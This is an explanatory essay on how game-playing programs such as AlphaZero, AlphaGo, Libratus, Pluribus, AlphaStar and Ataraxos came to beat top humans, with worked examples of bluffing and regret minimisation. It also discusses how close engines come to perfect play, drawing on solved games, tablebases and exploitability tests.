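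For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games with 800 simulations per move. This took about nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four. It also had exact knowledge of the rules, which it used in every simulation to work out the position after a move. (A successor called MuZero learned a model of the game to search with instead.)

### The matches

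Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the six-game rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5. The win was historic but weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Later matches were less close. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Leading players have since had little reason to play engines on equal terms.

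The change was much quicker in Go. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues report that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in this match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Fan was well below the top professionals, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move to which AlphaGo's policy network had given a probability of about one in ten thousand. The search had hardly looked at the move, because it gives very few tries to moves with a very low *P*.

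Around the new year of 2017, an improved AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and lost none of them. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0 at normal speed. Three games are weak evidence on their own, but a player with an even chance in each game would win 60 in a row only about once in 10^18 attempts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The opponents in all these matches played normal Go, and researchers later found unusual strategies that let even amateurs beat very strong Go programs.

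AlphaZero and Stockfish were both already far stronger than any human chess player when they played their first match in 2017. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Each program had one minute per move, which critics considered unfair to Stockfish because engines normally decide how long to spend on a move. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that the second match answered this objection by giving each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. It also won smaller matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book (a stored list of good opening moves).

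AlphaZero beat Stockfish by a modest margin, scoring 57% with 839 draws, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. But it searched only 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It lost with a thirtieth of the time, chess24 reported. These ratios understate AlphaZero's computation, because its large network needs far more computation per position and ran on specialised chips. The 2018 paper says only that each program ran on the hardware for which it was designed.

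AlphaZero won at chess mostly by using familiar ideas better than people do, rather than by finding a trick they had missed. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on what narrow AI suggests about general AI, points out that it rediscovered the openings that people have played for centuries and mostly pursued familiar aims, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, but more effectively and consistently. Go programs changed human ideas more. A commenter on the essay notes that they play openings that professionals had considered bad, and that people have since copied those openings.

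### Engines and people today

Magnus Carlsen's 2882 is the highest chess rating any human has reached. The same essay estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3500, and the website RamaChess, in *What is Stockfish 18 Elo?* (2026), rates Stockfish 18 at 3930 to 4060, depending on the time limit. Taken at face value, these figures put the engines about 600 to 1,200 points above Carlsen's peak. His expected score per game would be about 0.03 with a 600-point gap and 0.001 with a 1,200-point gap.

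Neither figure is very reliable, because engines get their ratings almost entirely from games against other engines. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about engine games unchanged. Only games between engines and people can establish how engine ratings compare with human ones, and there have been few serious games on equal terms since 2006. Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 for version 19 over version 18, but they measured both in games between the versions. Nobody knows how much these gains would improve results against people, who were already losing nearly every game.

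Chess programs are clearly stronger than human players. Stockfish's developers say that it beats any human even on old or low-end hardware. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, agree that the best human players can't meaningfully compete with software on an ordinary laptop. Their agreement carries some weight because they argue against the idea that AI will gain a similar advantage in running companies or countries.

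For some years, a person working with an engine could beat an engine alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament where teams could use any engines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. That advantage seems to have disappeared. Barak and Edelman call people "unnecessary" in chess and Go, and Gwern judged in 2018, several versions of Stockfish ago, that a human partner no longer helped. However, careful recent tests are hard to find. Correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, comes closest, but nearly all its top-level games now end in draws, which could hide a small human contribution.

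### How little of the tree they examine

In three minutes, AlphaZero examines about 10^7 chess positions, and the version of Stockfish it played examines about 10^10. Shannon estimated that chess has 10^43 positions, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10^47. Even on Shannon's lower figure, AlphaZero examines only about one position in 10^36 before it moves, and Stockfish about one in 10^33.

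AlphaZero did most of its searching in training, but even including training, it examined only a tiny fraction of legal chess positions. If a training game lasts about 100 half-moves, 44 million games with 800 simulations per move come to 3.5 × 10^12 positions, which is still less than one in 10^30. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so the share there is smaller by a factor of well over 10^100.

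A grandmaster who considered one position a second would get through 180 in the same three minutes. The grandmaster and both programs all examine almost none of the game's possible positions. Yet the programs win nearly every game, so being unable to search the whole tree does not keep players close in strength. The difference comes from how well they choose which positions to examine and how accurately they judge them, and neither skill requires a solution to the game. In chess, and in Go against opponents who play normally, approximate planning has been enough for decisive superiority.

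## How programs win at poker, and how close they came in StarCraft

Unlike chess and Go players, who see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, and players of the computer game StarCraft see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Hidden information is normal in business, diplomacy and war, so poker and StarCraft test approximate planning under a common condition that chess lacks.

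### Why good players bluff at random

In a very small poker game, Anna and Ben have put two chips in the pot. Anna holds a winning card or a losing card with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can bet one more chip or check. If she checks, they show their cards and the winner takes the pot. If she bets, Ben can call by adding a chip, or fold and give her the pot.

Anna should always bet a winning card. If she never bets a losing one, Ben will learn to fold whenever she bets, so she wins two chips on half the hands, an average of 1 per hand. If she bets every losing card too, Ben should always call. She then wins three chips half the time and loses one the other half, which also averages 1. But if she bluffs with exactly a third of her losing cards, she averages 1.33 chips whatever Ben does.

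A bluff wins Anna two chips if Ben folds and loses her one if he calls. His decision depends on how often he believes she bluffs, so a bluff has no fixed value. She also has to choose at random when to bluff, because Ben could exploit any pattern he noticed.

This is why the search methods of chess programs fail in poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm give the example of a program that looks one move ahead in rock-paper-scissors. If it assumes that the opponent picks each option a third of the time, all three of its options are worth zero, so it may as well play rock. But if it always plays rock, the opponent can switch to paper and win every time. The value of a position in such a game depends on how the players would have acted in other situations, so a program can't search one position in isolation.

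### What an equilibrium guarantees

In Anna's game, she should bluff with a third of her losing cards and Ben should call two thirds of her bets. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means one strategy for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players take turns in the better seat. Solving such a game means finding an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is its average loss to the opponent best suited to beat it, which is zero for an exact equilibrium.

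An equilibrium strategy does not necessarily win. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random breaks even on average against everybody, including an opponent who always plays rock. But in poker, opponents make mistakes that cost them money, so a player using an equilibrium strategy can win a lot without trying to exploit those mistakes.

With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each choose their spot from a different equilibrium, they probably won't be evenly spaced, and some would have done better elsewhere. There is also no known fast method for finding an equilibrium in games with more than two players.

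### Learning from regret

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, the main method for computing equilibria in poker. A program plays against itself for many rounds. After each round, it calculates a regret for every action at every decision, which is how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mix of actions. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices lead to that decision, then adds the result to a running total for the action. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

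Suppose that Anna starts by bluffing with half of her losing cards and Ben starts by calling half of her bets. A bluff is equally likely to win two chips or lose one, so it is worth +0.5, while a check is worth 0. Anna's mix therefore earns 0.25, so her regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. Ben faces an average of half a bluff for each bet with a winning card. Calling loses one chip against the winning card and wins three against a bluff, so it is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and his regrets are also +0.25 for calling and −0.25 for folding.

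| Round | Anna bluffs | Ben calls | Total for bluffing | Total for checking | Total for calling | Total for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −1.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 | −1.00 |

In round 2, only bluffing and calling have positive totals, so Anna always bluffs and Ben always calls. Every bluff loses a chip that a check would have saved, which adds 1 to her total for checking. In round 3 she bluffs 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25% of the time, and in round 4 she stops. Ben takes longer to adjust, but by round 8 he always folds, and by round 10 Anna is bluffing with about two thirds of her losing cards. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all the rounds approach the equilibrium, in which Anna bluffs with a third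 of her losing cards and Ben calls two thirds of the time.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this works in any two-player game in which one player wins what the other loses, as long as the players remember what they have seen and done. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

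### Simplifying the game and solving it again during play

The standard test for poker programs is no-limit Texas hold'em for two players. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear over four betting rounds, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in their paper on the program Libratus, put the game's size at 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to store a regret total for each.

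Programs therefore solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, that treats similar situations as identical. Libratus rounds bets to a limited set of sizes, since a bet of $101 is hardly different from one of $100. It also sorts the 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Libratus's solution to the smaller game is called its "blueprint" strategy.

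A blueprint alone was not enough to beat top players. In 2015, the program Claudico, which relied on abstraction, lost clearly to a team of professionals. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the detail lost through abstraction was the likely reason such programs fell short. Later programs recover that detail by solving the rest of the hand again partway through, when far fewer continuations remain.

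The new solution may rest on a wrong assumption about the opponent. If the program calculates the probabilities of the opponent's hands as though the opponent had followed the blueprint so far, someone who plays differently can take advantage. Libratus avoids this by letting the opponent in its calculation choose, for every possible hand, between playing on and taking a fixed amount equal to what that hand would earn against the blueprint. A new strategy that let some hands earn more than this amount would do badly in the calculation, because the opponent would play on with those hands. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the fixed amounts are off by at most Δ, the exploitability of the result is at most 2Δ above the lowest that re-solving could achieve.

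Libratus starts re-solving by the third betting round and calculates to the end of the hand. DeepStack re-solves at every decision and never stores a complete strategy. It keeps only how likely it was to reach the present situation with each hand it could hold, and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. It looks ahead only to the end of the betting round, where a neural network serves as the evaluation function. Unlike a chess program's evaluation function, this network takes as input the probability that each player holds each hand, and it returns a separate value for every hand instead of a single number.

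Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's method can get arbitrarily close to equilibrium, given an accurate enough network and enough computation. But the program considers only a few bet sizes so that it can decide within five seconds, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut. The proof is a good reason to use the method, but the program's strength had to be measured in matches.

### The poker matches

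Poker results are usually given in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths large in two-player poker, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. Luck makes such margins hard to measure. DeepStack won about half a big blind per hand on average, but the typical swing on a single hand was around 26 big blinds, judging by the reported significance.

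The DeepStack and Pluribus trials removed much of this luck with a method called AIVAT. If the next card raises the expected winnings of the program's hand by 600 units, according to the program's estimates, AIVAT subtracts 600 units from the result. It does the same for the program's random choices. These corrections average out to zero, so the adjusted result stays unbiased even when the program's estimates are inaccurate. In the DeepStack trial, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which made 3,000 hands about as informative as 130,000 would otherwise have been. In the Libratus match, the organisers dealt each hand twice with the sides reversed, so the program and the humans got the same cards.

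| Trial | Human opponents | Hands | Program's margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | about 24 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
| One Pluribus, 2019 | 5 at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | 1 at a time, 2 in all | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

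(The first two standard errors are estimates from the reported significance levels.)

DeepStack won by the largest margin but faced the weakest opposition. Its 33 opponents were self-declared professionals, only the top three would win prizes, and just 11 finished the 3,000 hands that the researchers had asked for. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. The other, who did best, lost an estimated 70 units per hand, which could have been due to chance.

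Libratus is better evidence that a program can beat the best players. Its four opponents were among the leading specialists in the two-player game, they had 20 days to look for weaknesses, and they were playing for shares of $200,000. It beat each of them. Libratus also changed during the match, because one of its modules used the opponents' bets to decide which missing parts of the blueprint to compute. The margin therefore measures how well a program that kept improving did against people who could also adapt.

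Pluribus played six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to win and regret minimisation isn't guaranteed to find one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that beat strong professionals in practice. Pluribus computes a blueprint strategy by self-play and refines it by search during the hand. Where the search stops, it assumes each player can continue in one of four ways: by following the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A plan that works against only one of these therefore does badly in the search. Pluribus also works out how it would play every hand it could be holding before it plays the one it has, so that its bets don't give its cards away. Computing the blueprint would have cost about $144 in rented computing time.

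The Pluribus results are good but less certain than the headlines suggested. Facebook AI, which co-developed the program, wrote that Pluribus won about $5 a hand at a dollar per chip, which professionals consider a decisive margin. But the 95% range for its winnings against five professionals runs from roughly −1 to 97 units per hand, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The result is significant (p = 0.028) because Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which tests only whether Pluribus was winning. In the other format, where one professional played five copies of Pluribus, Darren Elias lost 40 units per hand and Chris Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss was within the range of chance. Pluribus came out ahead in both formats, and every human participant had won over a million dollars at poker.

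In two-player poker, approximate planning has been enough to win decisively over a long match. It can't ensure such a win in a single evening, because no strategy removes the luck of the cards. At six-player tables, the evidence suggests that the program is better but doesn't establish by how much.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is harder to search than poker. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command up to hundreds of units in real time for about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) estimates that the program AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions per game. AlphaStar's policy network chooses each action directly from everything the program has observed so far, without searching a tree during play.

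DeepMind first trained the network to predict what people did in recorded games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. The network then improved by playing, but ordinary self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C, while C beats A. A program that learns to beat its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones.

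DeepMind's answer was a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents train against the whole league, past versions included, and most often against the opponents that beat them.
- Main exploiters train only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The exploiters' job is to keep beating the main agents in new ways until the main agents learn a defence, so they don't have to be good all-round players. The league started from imitation of human play, and human games remained important throughout. In a shortened experiment, a version trained without any human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. AlphaZero needed no human games, so the StarCraft result is weaker evidence than AlphaZero's that a program can discover good strategy by itself.

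AlphaStar's first wins over professionals became public in January 2019. The losers were TLO and MaNa, according to Packt Hub, and the score was 5–0 in both matches. Neither was among the world's very best players at the time, and TLO was not playing his usual race (the game has three, each with its own units).

Many players also thought the conditions were unfair. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, but in battles it briefly exceeded 1,000, and its clicks were far more precise than a person's. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. In a game broadcast live, MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera. One game is weak evidence, and that version had trained for less time, but the objection was reasonable, because quick and exact control of units wins battles in StarCraft without any better planning.

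For the next test, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and a stricter limit on its actions. Vinyals and colleagues report that its peak speed was now well below that of human players, and that TLO, a professional player and one of their co-authors, had approved the conditions. In their experiments, raising the speed limit made AlphaStar slightly worse, perhaps because it spent more of its training on fine control and less on strategy. With the camera, a version trained only by imitation beat the strongest ordinary built-in opponent in 87% of games, down from 96% without it.

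Under these rules, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public ladder, the online system that matches players of similar strength. DeepMind (2019) announced that it ranked above 99.8% of active players and had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. But the best professionals are in the remaining 0.2%. AlphaStar won 61 of its final 90 ladder games. Most of its opponents in those games were strong, but they were not chosen from among the world's best.

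Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder test also doesn't measure how AlphaStar would cope with repeated play, because opponents didn't know whom they were facing and could not practise against it. In their Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm note that people had learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota 2 programs as they gained experience, and suggest that this was because the training methods were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. AlphaStar did not play the very best professionals, apart from informal games at a convention in November 2019, where the former world champion Serral lost most of his games on unfamiliar equipment.

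AlphaStar played at a professional level, which is remarkable for a program that chooses its actions without search. But it did not show decisive superiority over the best humans. Nobody tested whether it could reliably beat them over a long match, under conditions both sides accepted and with time for the humans to study it.

### Other games with hidden information

OpenAI Five came closer in Dota 2, a real-time game between two teams of five. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played over 7,000 public games and won 99.4% of them, though a few teams found ways to beat it. The matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the results show superiority only in a reduced version of Dota 2.

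*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a real-time test that avoids the dispute over speed. Generals.io is a war game on a grid, much simpler than StarCraft, in which each player can make at most one move every half second and sees only the area around their own territory. A program that learned entirely by self-play, with no human data and no league, ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks. It beat one top player by 32 games to 18, and the player whom the community considers the best ever by 189 to 67. That second player still won about one game in four and, unlike AlphaStar's ladder opponents, had 256 games in which to find a weakness.

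Search also works when much more is hidden than in poker. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked player 16–4. The two played ten games a day for two days, so the human had a night to study the first ten.

The board game Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights another piece. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em, so a program cannot keep a value for each arrangement as DeepStack does for each poker hand. DeepMind's DeepNash, which played without search, reached the top three on an online platform in 2022, but the best humans remained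 stronger.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, replaced the full list of possible arrangements with a sample. Their program, Ataraxos, uses a network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the game so far. For each sampled arrangement, it plays the candidate moves a little way forward and estimates the resulting positions. It then shifts its usual move probabilities towards the moves that did well, rather than just playing the best one, because it needs to be unpredictable. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

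Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the game calls the best player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had days to prepare between games, and received a bonus for every win or draw. If the games were independent, a player equal to Niemeijer would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 4,000 matches. Twenty games against one opponent is a small sample, but a score of 85%, counting draws as half a win, is far outside the normal range for top-level play, where even strong players often lose to bad luck. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

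## How far the programs are from perfect play

A match shows which of two players is better, but not how close either is to perfect play. In most positions nobody knows what perfect play would be. Researchers at the University of Alberta (2024) asked whether they could estimate how close the best chess and Go programs come to it, and answered "In general: no". The exceptions include games small enough to solve, chess positions with few pieces, which have exact solutions, and poker, where a researcher can look for the strategy that wins the most from a given program.

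### Solved games

The computation that solved checkers ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of about five years when the problem looked too hard. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) explain in *Checkers Is Solved* that they worked backwards from the end of the game. They found the result of every position with one piece, used those results for the positions with two, and continued up to ten pieces, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line they needed ended in the database.

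The forward search examined about 10^14 positions. Together, the search and the database covered about one in four million of the 5 × 10^20 positions in checkers. The proof needed so few because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good enough reply to each of the opponent's moves.

Long before that, by 1996, the group's checkers program, Chinook, was much stronger than any human player, although according to Science News it still relied on rules of thumb to guess the best move. Its best human opponent, Marion Tinsley, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and he narrowly beat Chinook in 1992. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, and Chinook took the title.

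Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the solution the team first published in 2015. They ran a faster variant of regret minimisation on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so it is not quite an equilibrium.

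Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could notice the difference between Cepheus and perfect play. Someone who played the best possible counter-strategy against Cepheus for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years would play 61 million hands. The result of a single hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so even over that many hands, luck could easily shift the average by a thousandth of a big blind.

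More recently, *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw. A modified version of the program Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, which at the reported speed would take a single 3 GHz processor core some 1,300 years. The paper is a preprint by one author, who concedes that the result only just meets the definition of a weak solution, because some positions still take a lot of computation during play. Takizawa published the code and data, so others can check the result.

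| Game | Size | Perfect play | Solved | Programs against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 positions | Draw | 2007 | Well ahead by 1996 |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | 3 × 10^14 decision points | Dealer wins about 0.09 big blinds a hand | 2015, to within a tiny margin | Narrow win over professionals in 2008 |
| Othello | about 10^28 positions | Draw | 2023 (claimed) | Beat the world champion in 1997 |

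In all three games, programs beat leading human players years before anyone had a solution. *OLIVAW (2021)*, a paper about a later Othello program, reports that the best Othello software of its time systematically beat people. That software used stored openings, searched hundreds of millions of positions per move in the middle of the game, and played perfectly only for the last 20 to 30 moves.

A program that follows a weak solution can also miss chances to win. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may not exploit an opponent's blunders, and the checkers proof has the same limitation. A good heuristic program might therefore score better against weak players than a program that only follows a proof.

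Solving a game has sometimes shown that its best programs were weaker than people had thought. The two top programs for Awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, had a reputation for near-perfect play. After researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, as Husna and Müller (2025) recount in *Analysing KataGo*.

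Chess is unlikely to be solved soon. Shannon estimated that it has about 10^43 positions, so even if a proof needed as small a share of them as Takizawa's did, it would take about 10^15 times as much work.

### Chess with few pieces

Chess endings with few enough pieces have exact solutions. A tablebase lists the perfect-play result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebase.

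Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used smaller tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win was as good as a fast one. They tested a strong network and one that had barely started training, first with the network choosing moves alone and then with a search of 400 simulations. Adding up their counts for 20.6 million positions with four pieces gives these totals:

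| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network with search made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in three-piece endings. The search was very small by match standards, since AlphaZero's match hardware would have finished its 400 simulations in under a hundredth of a second.

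Without search, the network makes mistakes more often in rare situations. For example, a queen nearly always beats a rook, and only 3.4% of the positions tested with that material are draws. The strong network made mistakes in about 2% of those draws, but in only 0.25% of all queen-against-rook positions. With search, the only mistakes left in that ending were in positions where checkmate was many moves away.

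In one position, two of the three possible king moves win and the third only draws. The network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the better winning move 0.85. The search favored the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. Search corrects a mistake once it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately, which in this case were many moves ahead.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish and to a sample of five-piece endings. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength. Using their networks alone, Stockfish spoiled 7.5% of the draws with a bishop and knight against a pawn, and Leela spoiled 3.6%. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish's network rarely missed a win, but 87% of the wins it missed were in positions where it was attacking the pawn,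 and people seldom overlook such a capture.

These error rates do not carry over to a whole game. The test positions include many that no real game would reach, and positions with more pieces are harder. Husna and Müller report that some five-piece endings are already far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with a deep search. But an engine in a match can search far longer, and it can look up the ending in the tablebase instead of working it out.

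More search does not always help, though. *Chess AI (2021)* describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela had not found after examining 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of them on a different first move, because the winning line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

Go endings can be similarly difficult. Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 composed problems in which White can win by half a point. An exact solver handles such problems by dividing the board into separate small fights and calculating the value of each. With a search of 100 positions, KataGo found a winning move in about 16 of the 22. As the search grew, its success rate rose and then fell. In one problem it found no winning move at any depth tried, and in the longest searches it spent almost all its effort on a losing move. KataGo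 did better when it played the solver from easier endings, keeping its win in 90.8% of one set of games and all of another.

Human players make mistakes in simple endings too. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection (2016)* uses tablebases to find errors in recorded games, and reports high error rates among amateurs and "non-trivial" ones among the world's best players. These figures are not directly comparable with Leela's, because they come from positions that people reached in their own games.

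### What draws between engines show

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28–0 with 72 draws in a match reported by Silver and colleagues. Most experts believe that chess is a draw under perfect play. If they are right, Stockfish made at least one losing mistake in each of the 28 games it lost. The best chess engines draw most of their games against each other, but this match suggests that they are not necessarily close to perfect.

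A drawn game may also contain mistakes, because one player may make a losing move that the other fails to exploit. If experts are wrong and White can force a win, every draw contains a mistake. Haque and colleagues make a similar argument about programs that play against themselves. The starting position has only one correct result, so if these games sometimes end in a win and sometimes in a draw, at least some contain errors.

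A chess player can often lose a pawn through inaccurate play and still draw. Two engines that misjudge the same kind of position may also never exploit each other's mistakes in it. A long run of draws between them therefore shows only that neither often makes a mistake the other can exploit, not that they play almost perfectly.

Organisers of engine tournaments now often start games from unbalanced openings to get fewer draws. Each engine plays both sides of an opening, so if an engine wins with White and then draws with Black, at least one of the two games contains a mistake.

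Another way to detect errors on a full board is to look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks (2023)* describes several such tests. For instance, when a player has only one legal move, the position should have the same value before and after it. A position without pawns or castling should keep its value when rotated or reflected. If an engine gives two different values, at least one is wrong, but an engine can be consistent and still be mistaken.

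### Poker programs that could have lost heavily

In 2008 the program Polaris narrowly beat professionals at heads-up limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues report that the best counter-strategy would have beaten Polaris by 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand, nearly five times the margin that professionals consider large. None of the professionals knew this counter-strategy, so Polaris could win despite a serious weakness.

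Against Cepheus, which doesn't try to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, the same version of Polaris lost only 22 thousandths per hand. The program Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris, although its exploitability was nearly twice as high, at 441. Even a long match against a near-perfect opponent can therefore mislead about how exploitable a program is.

Cepheus also played visitors to a website. Among those who played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost 87 thousandths per hand, which was more than any of the older programs lost. These players may not have been professionals, but the comparison suggests why an exploitable program could beat good players. It could win as long as its errors cost less than its opponents' errors in the hands they actually played, even if it would have made large errors in other situations.

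The weaknesses were much larger in no-limit poker. Calculating a strategy's exact exploitability is not feasible there, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, looked for a lower bound. After each of the program's actions, their method, local best response, uses the program's strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again in the hand. Because this is a legal way to play, the best possible counter-strategy must win at least as much.

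"Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots" tested four leading programs, including those that had finished second and third in the 2016 computer championship, against local best response, a method that estimates the least a program would lose to a perfect opponent. Each program lost several big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three programs in the championship, so its results did not reveal the problem. The main cause was that the programs grouped similar cards together, which local best response could exploit because it took account of the exact cards.

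Local best response can also greatly underestimate how much a player could lose. With the stacks used in that test, the best counter-strategy would win about 50 big blinds per hand against a player who always calls, but the basic version of local best response wins only 34.

Newer programs have done much better on this test. Moravčík and colleagues applied it to DeepStack and found no way to win. That is good evidence that re-solving removed the most obvious weaknesses, but it does not prove that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, since a stronger method might still beat it.

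### Nim, where almost right is no help

AlphaZero's method can also fail at a game with a simple rule for perfect play, such as Nim, in which players take matches from piles. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022, since revised) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. It learned to play well on very small boards but became much worse as they added piles. It could manage only boards with fewer than ten piles, although they would have expected such a method to manage more than 50. Changing the training settings made little difference.

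The difficulty comes from parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. Suppose there are 20 places on a table, and each holds either one match or none. Two players take turns removing one match, and whoever takes the last one wins. The player to move wins if the number of matches is odd. Someone who can see only 19 of the places can't tell who is winning, because a single match reverses the answer. In chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess.

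A neural network normally learns by gradually improving a rough guess. With parity, there is often no rough guess that does better than chance, so training has nothing to improve. The value network can't distinguish good positions from bad ones, and the policy network can't direct the search towards good moves. On a large board, the search can't find them without that guidance, so it produces poor training data. Many of the game results are also misleading, because a player in a winning position often makes a mistake and loses. Zhou and Riis cite earlier experiments in which even a modest share of wrong answers in the training data stopped networks from learning parity on inputs of moderate length.

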